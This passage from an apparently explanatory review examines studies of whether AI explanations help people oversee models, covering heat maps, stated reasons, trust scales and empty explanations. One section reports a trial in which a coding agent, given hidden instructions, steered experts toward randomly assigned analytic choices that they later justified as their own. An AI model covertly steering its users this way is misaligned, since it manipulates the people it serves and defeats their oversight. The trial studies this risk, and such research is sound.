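| No AI | 10.0 |
| AI's guess only | 8.4 |
| AI's guess with its own heat map | 8.0 |
| AI's guess with the background model's heat map | 8.5 |
| AI's guess with random blobs | 8.7 |

Seeing the AI's guess helped, but the kind of heat map made no significant difference. People also stayed about as close to the AI's guess when the heat map showed random blobs. Their guesses were about half a year further from the AI's than with no heat map (95% confidence interval: 0.3 years closer to 1.5 years further away). This is consistent with a moderate loss of trust but rules out wholesale rejection. People rated the genuine heat maps 5.37 out of 7 for being understandable and reasonable, and the random ones 4.71.

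This is strong evidence that heat maps have little influence on individual decisions, but weaker evidence about whether they help people inspect a model. The faulty heat maps did not come from the model that made the guesses, so the guesses were equally good in every group and people lost nothing by ignoring the maps. One participant noticed that the AI had done badly at recognising faces, but wrote that "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". That is a sensible policy for someone whose job is to guess an age. An auditor with the same heat maps should be alarmed, because a model that uses the background may fail when the backgrounds change. Chu and colleagues did not ask participants whether the model was fit for release.

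The experiment did find a failure that matters for oversight. On photographs where humans guessed well and the AI guessed poorly, seeing the AI's guess increased people's errors by about 1.1 years compared with working without AI. The increase was still 1.1 years when people also saw the AI's own heat map.

### Warned and unwarned inspectors

An older experiment, in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), had a much more encouraging result. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad model that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed 27 people ten of its predictions, eight of which were correct. The two errors were a wolf without snow, classified as a husky, and a husky on snow, classified as a wolf. Participants said whether they trusted the model and which features they thought it was using, then answered again after seeing explanations of the same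 predictions.

The number who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25. Most of the labels were right, so visible errors can't explain this as easily as in the dog-breed experiment. But the two wrong labels were a strong clue, and 12 people had already spotted the pattern from the photos. The study also had no comparison group that looked again without explanations. Some people would probably have noticed the snow that way, although it is hard to believe that all 13 would have. Snow behind a wolf is also one of the easiest spurious signals to recognise.

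Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) followed up the dog-breed experiment with *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, in which they tried to reconcile such successes with the failures. They suspected that explanations work mainly for people who already know what to look for. Their example is an engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis on X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag.

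The researchers first made sure that their faulty models really were faulty. They added a spurious signal, such as a tag or a striped pattern, to images and measured how often it changed the model's answer:

*S* = P( *f*(*x* + signal) = *j* | *f*(*x*) ≠ *j* )

Here *f*(*x*) is the model's answer for image *x*, and *j* is the class that was paired with the signal in training. *S* is the probability that adding the signal to an image switches the model's answer to *j*, given that its original answer was different. The researchers called a model faulty if *S* was above 0.85, and sound if *S* was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

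They then recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, and again asked whether they would recommend a dog-breed model. They warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals but not the other. This time, a control group saw only the predictions.

Participants in the other arms saw one of three kinds of explanation. The first was SmoothGrad heat maps, as before. The second was concept scores, which measure how sensitive the model's answer is to a feature, such as floppy ears, that someone has defined with example images. The third was the training images that most influenced the model's performance on the case at hand. The table gives the median ratings, with an asterisk where the researchers marked a result as statistically significant.

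| Display | Sound model, unwarned | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, unwarned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influential training images | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| No explanation | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether people rejected the faulty model. Among the warned groups, only the one given concept scores did. No unwarned group rejected it, and the researchers concluded that none of the methods worked for unwarned people.

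Comparing each group with the control arm, however, suggests that the explanations made people more doubtful about the faulty model, though not enough to reject it. Unwarned people who saw no explanation gave the faulty model a 4, the same as the sound one, so the labels evidently didn't reveal the fault. With any of the three explanations, its rating fell to 3, and all three results were significant.

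Interpreting that fall requires comparing it with the ratings of the sound model. Unwarned people who saw influential training images also lowered their rating of the sound model to 3, so they had become more suspicious in general and no better at telling the models apart. Those who saw heat maps or concept scores still rated the sound model 4, which suggests that these two displays helped unwarned people slightly in telling the models apart.

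The same comparison weakens the evidence for the study's one success. Among people with concept scores, the warning lowered the rating of the faulty model from 3 to 2, but it also lowered the rating of the sound model from 4 to 3, so the gap between the models stayed at one point. The warning may have made these people stricter without making them better at spotting the fault.

These one-point differences deserve little confidence. In the warned control arm, people gave the faulty model a 4 and the sound model a 3, when the sound model should have scored higher. The medians are also too coarse to show every difference the statistical tests detected. Heat maps had a "significant" result for the sound model even where the median matched the control arm's. The reported tests compare explanations within each condition and don't directly test whether an explanation widened the gap between the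 two models.

The criterion for "rejection" also differs between the studies. In the follow-up, a median of 2 counts as rejecting the faulty model, but in the 2020 experiment, medians of 2, 2 and 3 for the background model did not count as a convincing rejection. The right standard depends on the purpose. A hospital needs someone to stop a faulty model, and a lukewarm rating from the average inspector won't do that. A researcher who wants to know whether an explanation has any effect should compare the ratings with those in the control arm. A study can easily report both the ratings and the comparison.

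Real auditors probably fall between the warned and unwarned groups. They know that models pick up spurious signals, but not which one this model has picked up. Concept scores are hard to use in that position because someone has to think of the hospital tag before the software can compute a score for it, and seeing a bar for "hospital tag" on a chart alerts auditors to that signal.

Heat maps don't require a guess in advance, but they can make sound models look faulty. The researchers calculated how closely heat maps for tagged dog photos resembled an ideal map that marked only the tag. The faulty models scored 0.71 to 0.88, depending on the method, and the sound models scored 0.73 to 0.81. An inspector who rejected every model whose heat map highlighted the tag would reject many sound ones. An experiment can detect this problem only if participants also see the sound model's heat maps for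 tagged images.

### Information that people can't see

If people can't tell faulty models from sound ones, the explanations may lack the necessary information, or people may be unable to extract it. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a reply to the follow-up, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) separated these possibilities. They trained 100 models with a spurious signal and 100 without, on images of simple shapes. They then trained a separate software classifier to identify which kind of model an explanation came from, and tested it on 60 models it had not seen. The classifier's accuracy is the explainer divergence score, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

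For heat maps, the classifier scored between 0.72 and 0.83 on one set of images and between 0.99 and 1.00 on the other. On the second set, it was at least 98% accurate even for images that didn't contain the signal and belonged to an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues say these heat maps had no obvious sign that a person could use. They conclude that explanations often contain substantial information about spurious signals in a form that people can't perceive.

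This is a good answer to the claim that the explanations are empty. It doesn't show that they are useful to an inspector, because no people took part in the experiment. The classifier also had an advantage over an unwarned person, since it was trained on explanations from 140 models, with the correct answer for each, and half of those models had the signal it had to detect. The reply's title refers to "unknown" spurious correlations, but the classifier's training data included examples of this one.

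The score is still worth computing before a study with people. If it is close to 0.5 for a capable classifier, the explanations probably contain little that an inspector could use, so there is little reason to recruit participants. If it is high and people still fail, the display or their training may be at fault, and software that reads the explanations might do the inspection better.

### Choosing the cases and the question

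A study can make inspection too easy through its choice of cases, even if it has a control arm and uses a model that gives correct outputs for faulty reasons. In the dog-breed experiment, the researchers tested the background model on images with the matching backgrounds. Idahl and colleagues criticise the common practice of showing people only cases that contain the fault, since a real inspector doesn't know which cases those are.

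In one example, researchers removed every negative review containing the word "movie" from a dataset of film reviews, then trained a model on the rest to tell positive reviews from negative ones. On test reviews that contained the word, the model's accuracy dropped to 47.5%, about the same as guessing. But fewer than 3.3% of the reviews contained it. An inspector who reads 20 randomly chosen reviews has at least an even chance of never seeing one, and the explanations for the other reviews may all look normal. Researchers should therefore choose cases by a rule that an auditor could follow without knowing the fault, and report both how many inspectors saw an affected case and how many caught the problem.

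Studies also need an outcome measure that is harder to sway than willingness to recommend the model. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) tested whether persuasive filler in an explanation could convince online participants that a biased model was fair and useful, and its title reports that it did. The researchers also read participants' written comments to see whether they had noticed that the model discriminated by race or gender. A comment that the model relies on the hospital tag shows that the participant found the fault, whereas a low rating may only reflect dislike of the heat map's colours. A study that asks inspectors to approve or block each model and to say what is wrong with it can count correct detections on the faulty models and false alarms on the sound ones.

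## Asking people for their reasons

Many studies ask participants why they made a decision. Participants can be sincere and still wrong about their reasons, and researchers have no known correct answer to compare them with. They do have one when they ask participants what is wrong with a model, because they built the fault themselves. So if most participants say they rejected a model because of its labels, that doesn't show that the heat maps had no effect.

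### Four ways to ask

A forced-choice reason question makes participants pick one reason from a fixed list. It is popular because people can answer it in seconds and researchers can count the answers immediately. The dog-breed experiment used a version with four listed reasons and room to write another. Researchers can also let participants tick every reason that applied.

With free text, participants describe their reasons in their own words and researchers sort the answers into categories. This takes much more work, and the researchers may disagree about how to sort the answers. In a think-aloud study, participants say what they are thinking while they work, and researchers analyse the recording. The other methods usually collect reasons after the decision, when participants may have forgotten some of what they were thinking.

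### What a list does to the answers

Giving people a list of possible answers can change which answers they give. After the 2008 US presidential election, the Pew Research Center asked voters which issue had mattered most in deciding their vote, giving only some of them a list of five issues. Of the voters given the list, 58% picked the economy, compared with 35% of those without it. Only 8% of voters with the list gave an answer that wasn't on it, compared with 43% of those without.

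Some differences are much larger. Schuman and Presser (1981), in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*, asked Americans what was most important for children to learn to prepare them for life. When given a list, 61.5% chose "To think for themselves", but only 4.6% gave that answer without one. In *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion* (1987), Schuman and Scott listed four national problems that people rarely name, such as the quality of public schools. In response to an open question, 2.4% of people named any of the four. When shown the list, 60% chose one of them, although they could name something else.

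The open question isn't necessarily more accurate than a list, because people leave out things that seem obvious or don't come to mind, and a list reminds them. It is hard to believe that only one American in twenty cares strongly whether children learn to think for themselves. So if 12% of participants in an AI study say they relied on the explanation, that figure partly depends on how the researchers asked.

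Allowing only one choice also hides joint causes, because someone who rejected an output for two reasons has to drop one. It favours the most salient reason too. If a heat map made someone look more carefully at a label and see that it was wrong, that person will probably pick the label as their reason, because a wrong label is easier to point to and defend.

Letting people tick several reasons fixes the first problem but not the second, and doesn't show how much each reason mattered. People also tick fewer items on such a list than they endorse when they have to answer yes or no to each one, as Smyth, Dillman and colleagues found in *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys* (2006).

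### Two grounds for the same rejection

Suppose an AI recommends approving a loan whose monthly repayments are higher than the applicant's income. This is a visible error. The explanation adds that the recommendation depended mostly on the applicant's postcode, which is another good reason to reject it. A hundred loan officers review the case, and they fall into four groups (the numbers are invented):

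- 60 would reject the recommendation on either ground alone.
- 20 would reject it only if they noticed both problems.
- 5 overlook the income and reject it because of the postcode.
- 15 accept it regardless.

With the explanation on the screen, 85 officers reject the recommendation. When asked for a single reason, 80 of them pick the income and 5 pick the explanation. The researcher reports that the explanation accounted for 6% of rejections.

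An experiment that removed the explanation would give a different result. The table also includes a second application, in which the income is fine but the AI still relied on the postcode.

| | Rejections with the explanation | Rejections without it |
|---|---|---|
| Income too low (visible error) | 85 | 60 |
| Income fine (no visible error) | 65 | 0 |

The explanation caused 25 rejections of the first application, five times as many as the officers' answers indicated, and 65 rejections of the second. Most of the difference comes from the 60 officers who would have rejected on either ground. When the income is visibly too low, removing the explanation doesn't change their decisions, so even a randomised experiment can't show that they would have rejected because of the explanation alone. To detect this, the experiment has to include cases without visible errors.

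Letting the officers tick several reasons would produce the opposite mistake. If the 80 who had noticed both problems ticked both, all 85 rejections would appear to involve the explanation, although removing it would prevent only 25 of them. Asking instead, "Would you have rejected this without the explanation?" would require the officers to predict their own behaviour on a screen they never saw.

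### What people know about their own reasons

Psychologists have long doubted that people can accurately report the reasons for their judgements. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to those causes. In one demonstration, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

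Nisbett and Wilson thought that people work out their reasons from common-sense theories about what usually influences a decision. They described an experiment in which students rated a job applicant from a file. The researchers varied facts about the applicant, such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee during an interview, to measure how much each one changed the ratings. The students were mostly wrong about how much each fact had influenced them, except in their ratings of the applicant's intelligence, where common sense happened to be right. Their answers closely matched the guesses of other people, who hadn't seen the file, about how such facts would affect someone's judgement.

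Professional experience doesn't prevent people from misreporting their reasons. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, recounts an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed the agents, who had seven to nine years of experience on average, as much as they swayed undergraduates. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it and credited the property's features and their professional judgement.

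People may even defend decisions they never made. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photo they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most 26% of the swaps. Some justified their choice with details that only the rejected photo had, such as earrings. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

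Stated reasons can still be useful despite these results. The stocking shoppers may have accurately reported what they thought about each pair, without knowing that the order had shaped those thoughts. Better questions can also help. In *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues repeated the photo experiment, but for some choices a trained interviewer first guided participants through a detailed description of how they had chosen. Participants noticed 80% of the swaps for those choices. Few AI studies could provide an expert interview for every decision, though, and a list of four reasons is far less thorough.

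### When thinking aloud works

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied to the sceptics by arguing that people can accurately report the thoughts they are currently paying attention to, and can often still do so immediately after a short task. Reports become unreliable when researchers ask about something participants never attended to, wait too long to ask, or ask what caused participants' behaviour instead of what they were thinking. On this view, Nisbett and Wilson had mostly asked questions that nobody could answer from memory.

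The procedure is therefore strict. The participant says what comes to mind, and the experimenter only says something like "keep talking" after a silence. Asking "Why did you accept that recommendation?" instead requires the participant to construct an explanation, which may change how they do the task.

Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) tested that prediction in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, a meta-analysis of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Plain thinking aloud had almost no effect on accuracy compared with working silently (a correlation of −0.03). People who had to describe or explain their thoughts performed better than those who worked silently. Both procedures tended to slow people down.

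An experimenter who keeps asking participants to justify themselves may make them more careful than they would be at work, and so overstate how well they catch an AI's errors. The meta-analysis concerns accuracy, and doesn't show that strict thinking aloud leaves preferences or attention unchanged. In the meal study, the 11 people who thought aloud preferred a different kind of explanation from the people who decided silently, although the two groups also came from different populations. Experts may also recognise a problem so quickly that they have little to say when thinking aloud.

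Thinking aloud is most useful for learning how people check an AI's work. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) reports a study of 20 professionals who thought aloud while doing a company's data-science hiring assessment with the same AI agent. Those who delegated more work finished more of it but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's outputs, but they finished less.

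A questionnaire would probably have missed much of this. But the recordings can't show whether delegation caused the invalid solutions, because participants decided how much to delegate and the less skilled may have delegated more.

### A trial with a secret coin flip

A trial at the AI company Anthropic measured an agent's influence experimentally and then compared it with participants' own accounts. For *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of actions such as a policy or a treatment. They wanted to test the assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial, *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026).

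The participants analysed data from a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. They had to estimate how much the service had raised productivity, then recommend either extending it to all farms or closing it. The board wanted a gain of about 3–4%, according to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. Each participant worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

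The task involved five decisions with two defensible options each, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, describes.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| Method of comparison | Compare productivity levels, adjusting for other differences | Compare changes over time |
| Farms covered | All members | Farms enrolled in the service |
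| Weighting | By production | Every farm equally |
| Recommendation | Close the service | Extend it |

For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent received its side in instructions hidden from participants. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, reports that the instructions also told the agent to stay honest, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted its position.

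On the first four decisions, participants chose the agent's side 86% of the time. When the agent disagreed with a side they had already taken, they switched in 60% of cases. They were 53 percentage points more likely to switch than when the agent agreed. Research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence.

### Measuring influence without an answer key

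The reliance table requires knowing whether the AI's output is right. Neither option was wrong here, so following the agent couldn't count as overreliance or appropriate reliance. Random assignment avoids this problem because the researchers only have to compare people whose agent favoured one option with people whose agent favoured the other.

Let *a* be the share of people who choose option A when the agent favours A, and *b* the share who choose A when the agent favours B. The coin flip makes the two groups alike on average, so the effect of the agent's lean is *a* − *b*. If the groups are the same size, the share of people who follow the agent is

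(*a* + 1 − *b*) / 2 = 50% + (*a* − *b*) / 2

Suppose analysts ignore the agent and 90% of them prefer option A. Then 90% will agree with the agent when it favours A and 10% will agree when it favours B, which averages 50%. So 50% is the right baseline even when one option is much more popular. An agreement rate of 86% corresponds to the 72-percentage-point effect that Herdagdelen and colleagues report.

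The direct effect of the agent's lean on the final recommendation was less certain, at an estimated 17 points (*p* = 0.069, not statistically significant). The earlier choices may have mattered more, since they could push the estimated gain above or below the board's threshold. In an exploratory analysis, the assigned leans alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This result comes from only 50 people and needs repeating, but it suggests that an agent could steer a recommendation through technical choices without arguing for it.

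### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, participants recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. A researcher who saw only these answers might have concluded that the agent contributed little to the analysis.

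The question asked the analysts to justify their choices, so the 15% doesn't measure how many knew they had been influenced. "The agent suggested it" is a poor justification for a statistical method, and a careful analyst who found the agent's argument convincing would give the argument instead. The result shows that written justifications are a poor way to detect influence, which matters because organisations often treat a signed justification as evidence of independent judgement. It doesn't show what the analysts would have said if asked directly whether the agent had influenced them.

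Herdagdelen and colleagues also leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along. KIberblick reports that in 77% of decisions (the same as the earlier figure by coincidence), the agent stated its view before the participant had taken a side. In 39%, the participant neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. That looks like going along, but these participants could also have been persuaded by a good argument without saying so.

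A follow-up could separate participants who were persuaded from those who just went along. A week later, participants would analyse a similar dataset without the agent and choose their own methods. Those who had been persuaded should mostly keep the option the agent had argued for, whereas the choices of those who had gone along should depend much less on which option that was. The difference matters for oversight because people who consider the agent's argument before accepting it are still an imperfect check on the agent, while people who just go along are no check at all.

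The trial also can't separate the effect of the agent's arguments from the effect of its preference alone, because every agent both favoured an option and argued for it. Measuring what the reasons added, as an explanation study must, would have required another group whose agent named its preferred option without giving reasons.

The trial also does not show that following the agent was unwise. 凤凰网 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with AI, and that the median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. Someone who has just watched an agent write better code than they could has some reason to accept its view on weighting, too.

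The result also may not generalize, because the trial used one task with synthetic data, and the participants knew the methods but were new to the subject. Nearly a third had at most two years of experience in data analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started. The instructions made the agent argue for one side, which an ordinary agent might do less persistently. But even without instructions to favour anything, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs, so teams that all use it could easily make the same choices and mistake this for independent agreement.

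### Ticked boxes and eye movements

Studies of explanations still often rely on what people say they used. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Copenhagen, includes a study of how evidence and explanations help people check a model's verdicts on factual claims. Participants ticked what they had relied on. This is better than making them choose one thing, since someone can easily use both the evidence and the explanation. But a tick still records what a person believes they used, and conscientious participants may tick "evidence" because a good fact-checker is supposed to read it.

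Researchers can at least use eye tracking to check whether people looked at an explanation. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, had nurses and shift planners wear eye-tracking glasses and think aloud while they used a prototype scheduling system. The system suggested changes to a shift plan, which participants could accept or decline, and gave a short explanation for each, such as "reduction of overstaffing". Participants generally liked the explanations, but these did not significantly change how often they accepted the suggestions or how confident they were.

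Some people never saw the explanations, so the explanations couldn't have affected them. This changes how to interpret a null result. If 60% of participants look at an explanation and it raises correct rejections by an average of 6 points across all participants, the effect among those who looked is 6 / 0.6 = 10 points. A designer might then get a larger benefit by moving the explanation to where more people will see it than by rewriting it.

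Researchers shouldn't estimate the effect of looking at an explanation by comparing people who looked with people who didn't, because careful people are probably more likely both to read an explanation and to catch errors without it. People may also look at an explanation without using it. A nurse may read "reduction of overstaffing", decide that it adds nothing, and judge the AI's suggestion from the shift plan.

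### Testing a stated reason

Researchers can treat a stated reason as a prediction. If people say they rejected an output because of the explanation, they should reject fewer such outputs when the explanation is missing. Researchers can test this by randomly removing the explanation or replacing it with an uninformative one.

The test works best with two separate sets of cases. In the first, the software randomly shows or hides the explanation for each case, and participants don't have to give reasons. In the second, participants see every explanation and say what they relied on. The sets should run in this order because having to explain a decision may make people more careful afterwards. The first set should also include wrong outputs with no visible error.

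Researchers can then compare participants who said they used the explanations with those who said they didn't. Suppose the first group rejects 60% of wrong outputs when shown explanations and 58% when not, while the second group rejects 60% and 40%. The explanations would have helped mainly the people who denied using them, so the participants' answers would be badly misleading. If the pattern were reversed, researchers would have some grounds to trust the same question in a similar study.

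Researchers can also vary the content of the reasons. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan et al., 2026) gave 121 people three AI advisers for everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or spend more time with one's children. One adviser recommended the option that fitted the participant's values and gave reasons based on those values. Another recommended the same option but gave reasons based on the competing value. The third appealed to the participant's values but recommended the other option.

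Participants most often chose the adviser that shared their reasons but not their decision, in 40% of cases. This was 8.3 points more than the adviser that matched them on both and 10.1 points more than the one that matched only their decision. Park and colleagues conclude that people seeking advice favour shared reasons. But the two advisers that agreed with participants' decisions differed only in their reasons, and their shares were less than two points apart. People may have been curious about a case for the other side. Asking participants why they chose an adviser could have suggested this explanation, and a fourth adviser that disagreed with both their decision and their reasons would have helped to test it.

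## Ratings of trust, understanding and preference

Researchers ask participants for their reasons for particular decisions less often than they ask for an overall opinion of the AI or its explanations, given on a five- or seven-point scale. These ratings are easy to collect and need no answer key, and some evaluations rely mainly on them. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to rate two kinds of explanation for a system that detects fake product reviews. Participants rated written explanations higher than highlighted words on understandability, satisfaction, trust, persuasiveness and decision support. But the decision support ratings were also opinions, and a more persuasive explanation is a drawback whenever the system is wrong.

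### What people rate

A trust questionnaire is a list of statements that participants agree or disagree with, and the trust score is usually the average of their answers. Sun's fact-checking study used ten statements. Some are about the system's competence or honesty, some about its developers' good intentions, and some about the participant's own plans ("I would not hesitate to use the information"). Someone who thinks the developers are well-meaning and the system is useless could get the same average as someone who thinks the opposite. The thesis calls the scale "subjective reliance", but none of the statements measure whether participants relied on the system.

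The most widely used trust scale in this field is the Trust between People and Automation scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automation in general. It has seven statements about trust and five about distrust. Many researchers who use it for AI change the wording.

### How researchers validate a scale

To build a scale and check its construct validity, researchers usually start by writing a pool of statements and piloting them. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) piloted 14 statements on five topics, including competence and warmth. It collected 200 responses and kept the 127 that passed attention checks. The answers fell into three groups rather than five, so people's opinions did not follow the planned topics.

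Factor analysis finds such groups by looking at which answers rise and fall together. Researchers also report internal consistency, the extent to which the statements agree with each other. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which in its standardised form is

α = *k r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*)

where *k* is the number of statements and *r* is the average correlation between them. If *r* is 0.5, a scale with three statements has an alpha of 0.75 and one with twelve has 0.92. A long list of similar statements will therefore get a high alpha even if it measures the wrong thing. Researchers also have to check that the scores correlate with related measures, and that they differ between systems that deserve different levels of trust.

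Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, did all this for the Jian scale. Each of their 1,485 participants watched a video of a self-driving car and a video of a chatbot. One system worked well and the other failed badly. The failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian, and the failing chatbot got basic facts wrong, such as the colour of the sky.

The scale's creators treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension, but the data didn't fit this model well. A common measure of misfit, which should be below 0.06, was 0.157 with one dimension. With separate dimensions for trust and distrust, it fell to 0.103, which is still too high, although two other measures of fit were then acceptable. Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting separate scores for trust and distrust, but many researchers reverse the distrust answers and average all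 twelve answers into one score.

People gave much higher trust scores to the systems that worked, which is some evidence that the scale measures what it should. But the failures were glaring, and participants only watched the AI. They never had to decide whether to follow it, so the experiment couldn't test whether trust scores predict reliance. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review, describes a later validation by McGrath and colleagues in which a three-statement version of the scale predicted people's intention to rely on the AI. That is closer to testing reliance, but intentions are still self-reported.

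Most studies of trust in AI don't report such checks on their questionnaires, according to Scharowski and colleagues. Many use a single question or statements written for that study, which makes it hard to compare trust scores across studies.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that a system will help when the outcome is uncertain and there is something to lose, while reliance is a behavior. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said in interviews that they had little trust in AI because it hallucinated and was weak at mathematics. They still relied on it heavily, partly because it was socially easier to approach than a human expert.

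*The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) pooled published correlations between people's trust ratings and their use of automation. The weighted average correlation was 0.15, so trust explained about 2% of the variation in use. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 55% of people with above-average trust would also show above-average use, compared with 50% by chance.

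The individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and the highest came from a study of only six people. The studies concerned automated aids, most of which gave no explanations. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed the same question and again found that the correlation across people was quite low.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) seems to contradict this, but its correlations are between group averages rather than individual decisions. Participants rated their trust after every interaction with an AI assistant. The researchers grouped the interactions by trust level and found a correlation of between 0.80 and 0.95 between trust and the average rate of switching to the AI's answer. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual decisions. Suppose there are ten trust levels, and the rate of switching rises steadily from 40% at the lowest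 to 58% at the highest. The correlation between the ten averages is 1, while the correlation across individual decisions is only about 0.11. So trust may shift behaviour in a consistent direction and still be a poor guide to what a particular person will do.

For oversight, it matters whether trust leads people to rely on AI too much or too little. *Adjust for Trust* found that people with higher trust had less underreliance but more overreliance, so higher trust did not clearly make them better at telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust across 90 studies. We can't tell whether that is desirable without knowing how good the systems were.

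Trust ratings don't reliably follow a system's quality. Patton and Wickens found that making automation more reliable raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, people's use of the advice followed changes in its reliability, but their trust ratings didn't change.

A trust rating is the right outcome measure if the research question is about an attitude, such as whether patients feel comfortable with an AI reading their scans. If the question is whether an explanation changes decisions, researchers should measure reliance instead. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 reliance experiments they reviewed also collected ratings. Collecting both is fine as long as researchers don't use the ratings as evidence that reliance was appropriate.

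### Explanations with nothing in them

Psychologists call an explanation "placebic" if it sounds like a reason but contains no information. The idea comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), in which Langer, Blank and Chanowitz had someone ask to go ahead of people at a photocopier. Adding "because I have to make copies" worked about as well as a real reason when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when it was larger.

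People might be satisfied by any text that appears where they expect an AI's explanation. Two papers from late 2025 tested this by comparing no explanation, empty explanations and informative ones. In the first, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), online workers solved chess puzzles with an AI assistant and then solved five more alone. One empty explanation read "This move is the most advantageous". The informative explanation for the same move was that the pawn was attacking the king and rook at once.

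Each attempt scored 1/√(moves × seconds), so quick solutions with few mistakes scored highest. On the test, people who had received informative explanations averaged 0.129, compared with 0.102 for empty explanations and 0.110 for none. Only the difference between informative and empty explanations was statistically significant. The researchers discarded incomplete, slow and error-filled attempts. This left 20 to 25 people per group and may have removed different kinds of people from each.

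The groups' ratings of the practice session, the assistant and its explanations didn't differ significantly. Shymanski and colleagues took this as support for their view that people are equally satisfied with either kind of explanation. But about 30 people per group answered the questionnaire, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

The second experiment in *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) dealt with this problem. In it, 189 people, split into three groups of 63, chose the age at which fictional Americans should start claiming their state pension. Explanations appeared after each practice case. The empty ones were statements such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run". The informative ones added a reason, for example that this person would live long and so should wait for larger monthly payments.

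When people judged ten new cases without help, their estimates were off by an average of 2.52 years after informative explanations, 3.05 after empty ones and 2.87 after none. The researchers compared satisfaction with the assistant after empty and informative explanations using an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin. The data ruled out a difference of more than half a point on the seven-point scale, but only just (*p* = 0.048).

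This is decent evidence that satisfaction ratings can fail to reflect a difference in usefulness, but the wording of the questions was probably a large part of the reason. Two of the three statements about the assistant were about enjoyment, and people can enjoy using an assistant that doesn't help them. On three other statements, about whether the explanations had helped, the informative explanations scored 0.3 standard deviations higher. The difference wasn't significant, but reliably detecting one that small would take about 175 people per group. People who rated the explanations as more helpful also made smaller errors (a correlation of −0.32). But they gave these ratings after the test, when they had already seen their errors on every case, so they may just have been reporting how well they had done.

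Neither experiment found that empty explanations satisfied people more than no explanation. In the pension study, the only ratings that allowed this comparison were of whether the practice had prepared people for the test, which is at most loosely related to satisfaction in the ordinary sense. An earlier study of a nutrition app by Eiband and colleagues did find that empty explanations raised trust about as much as real ones, but it was small.

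### Preferring one format, checking better with another

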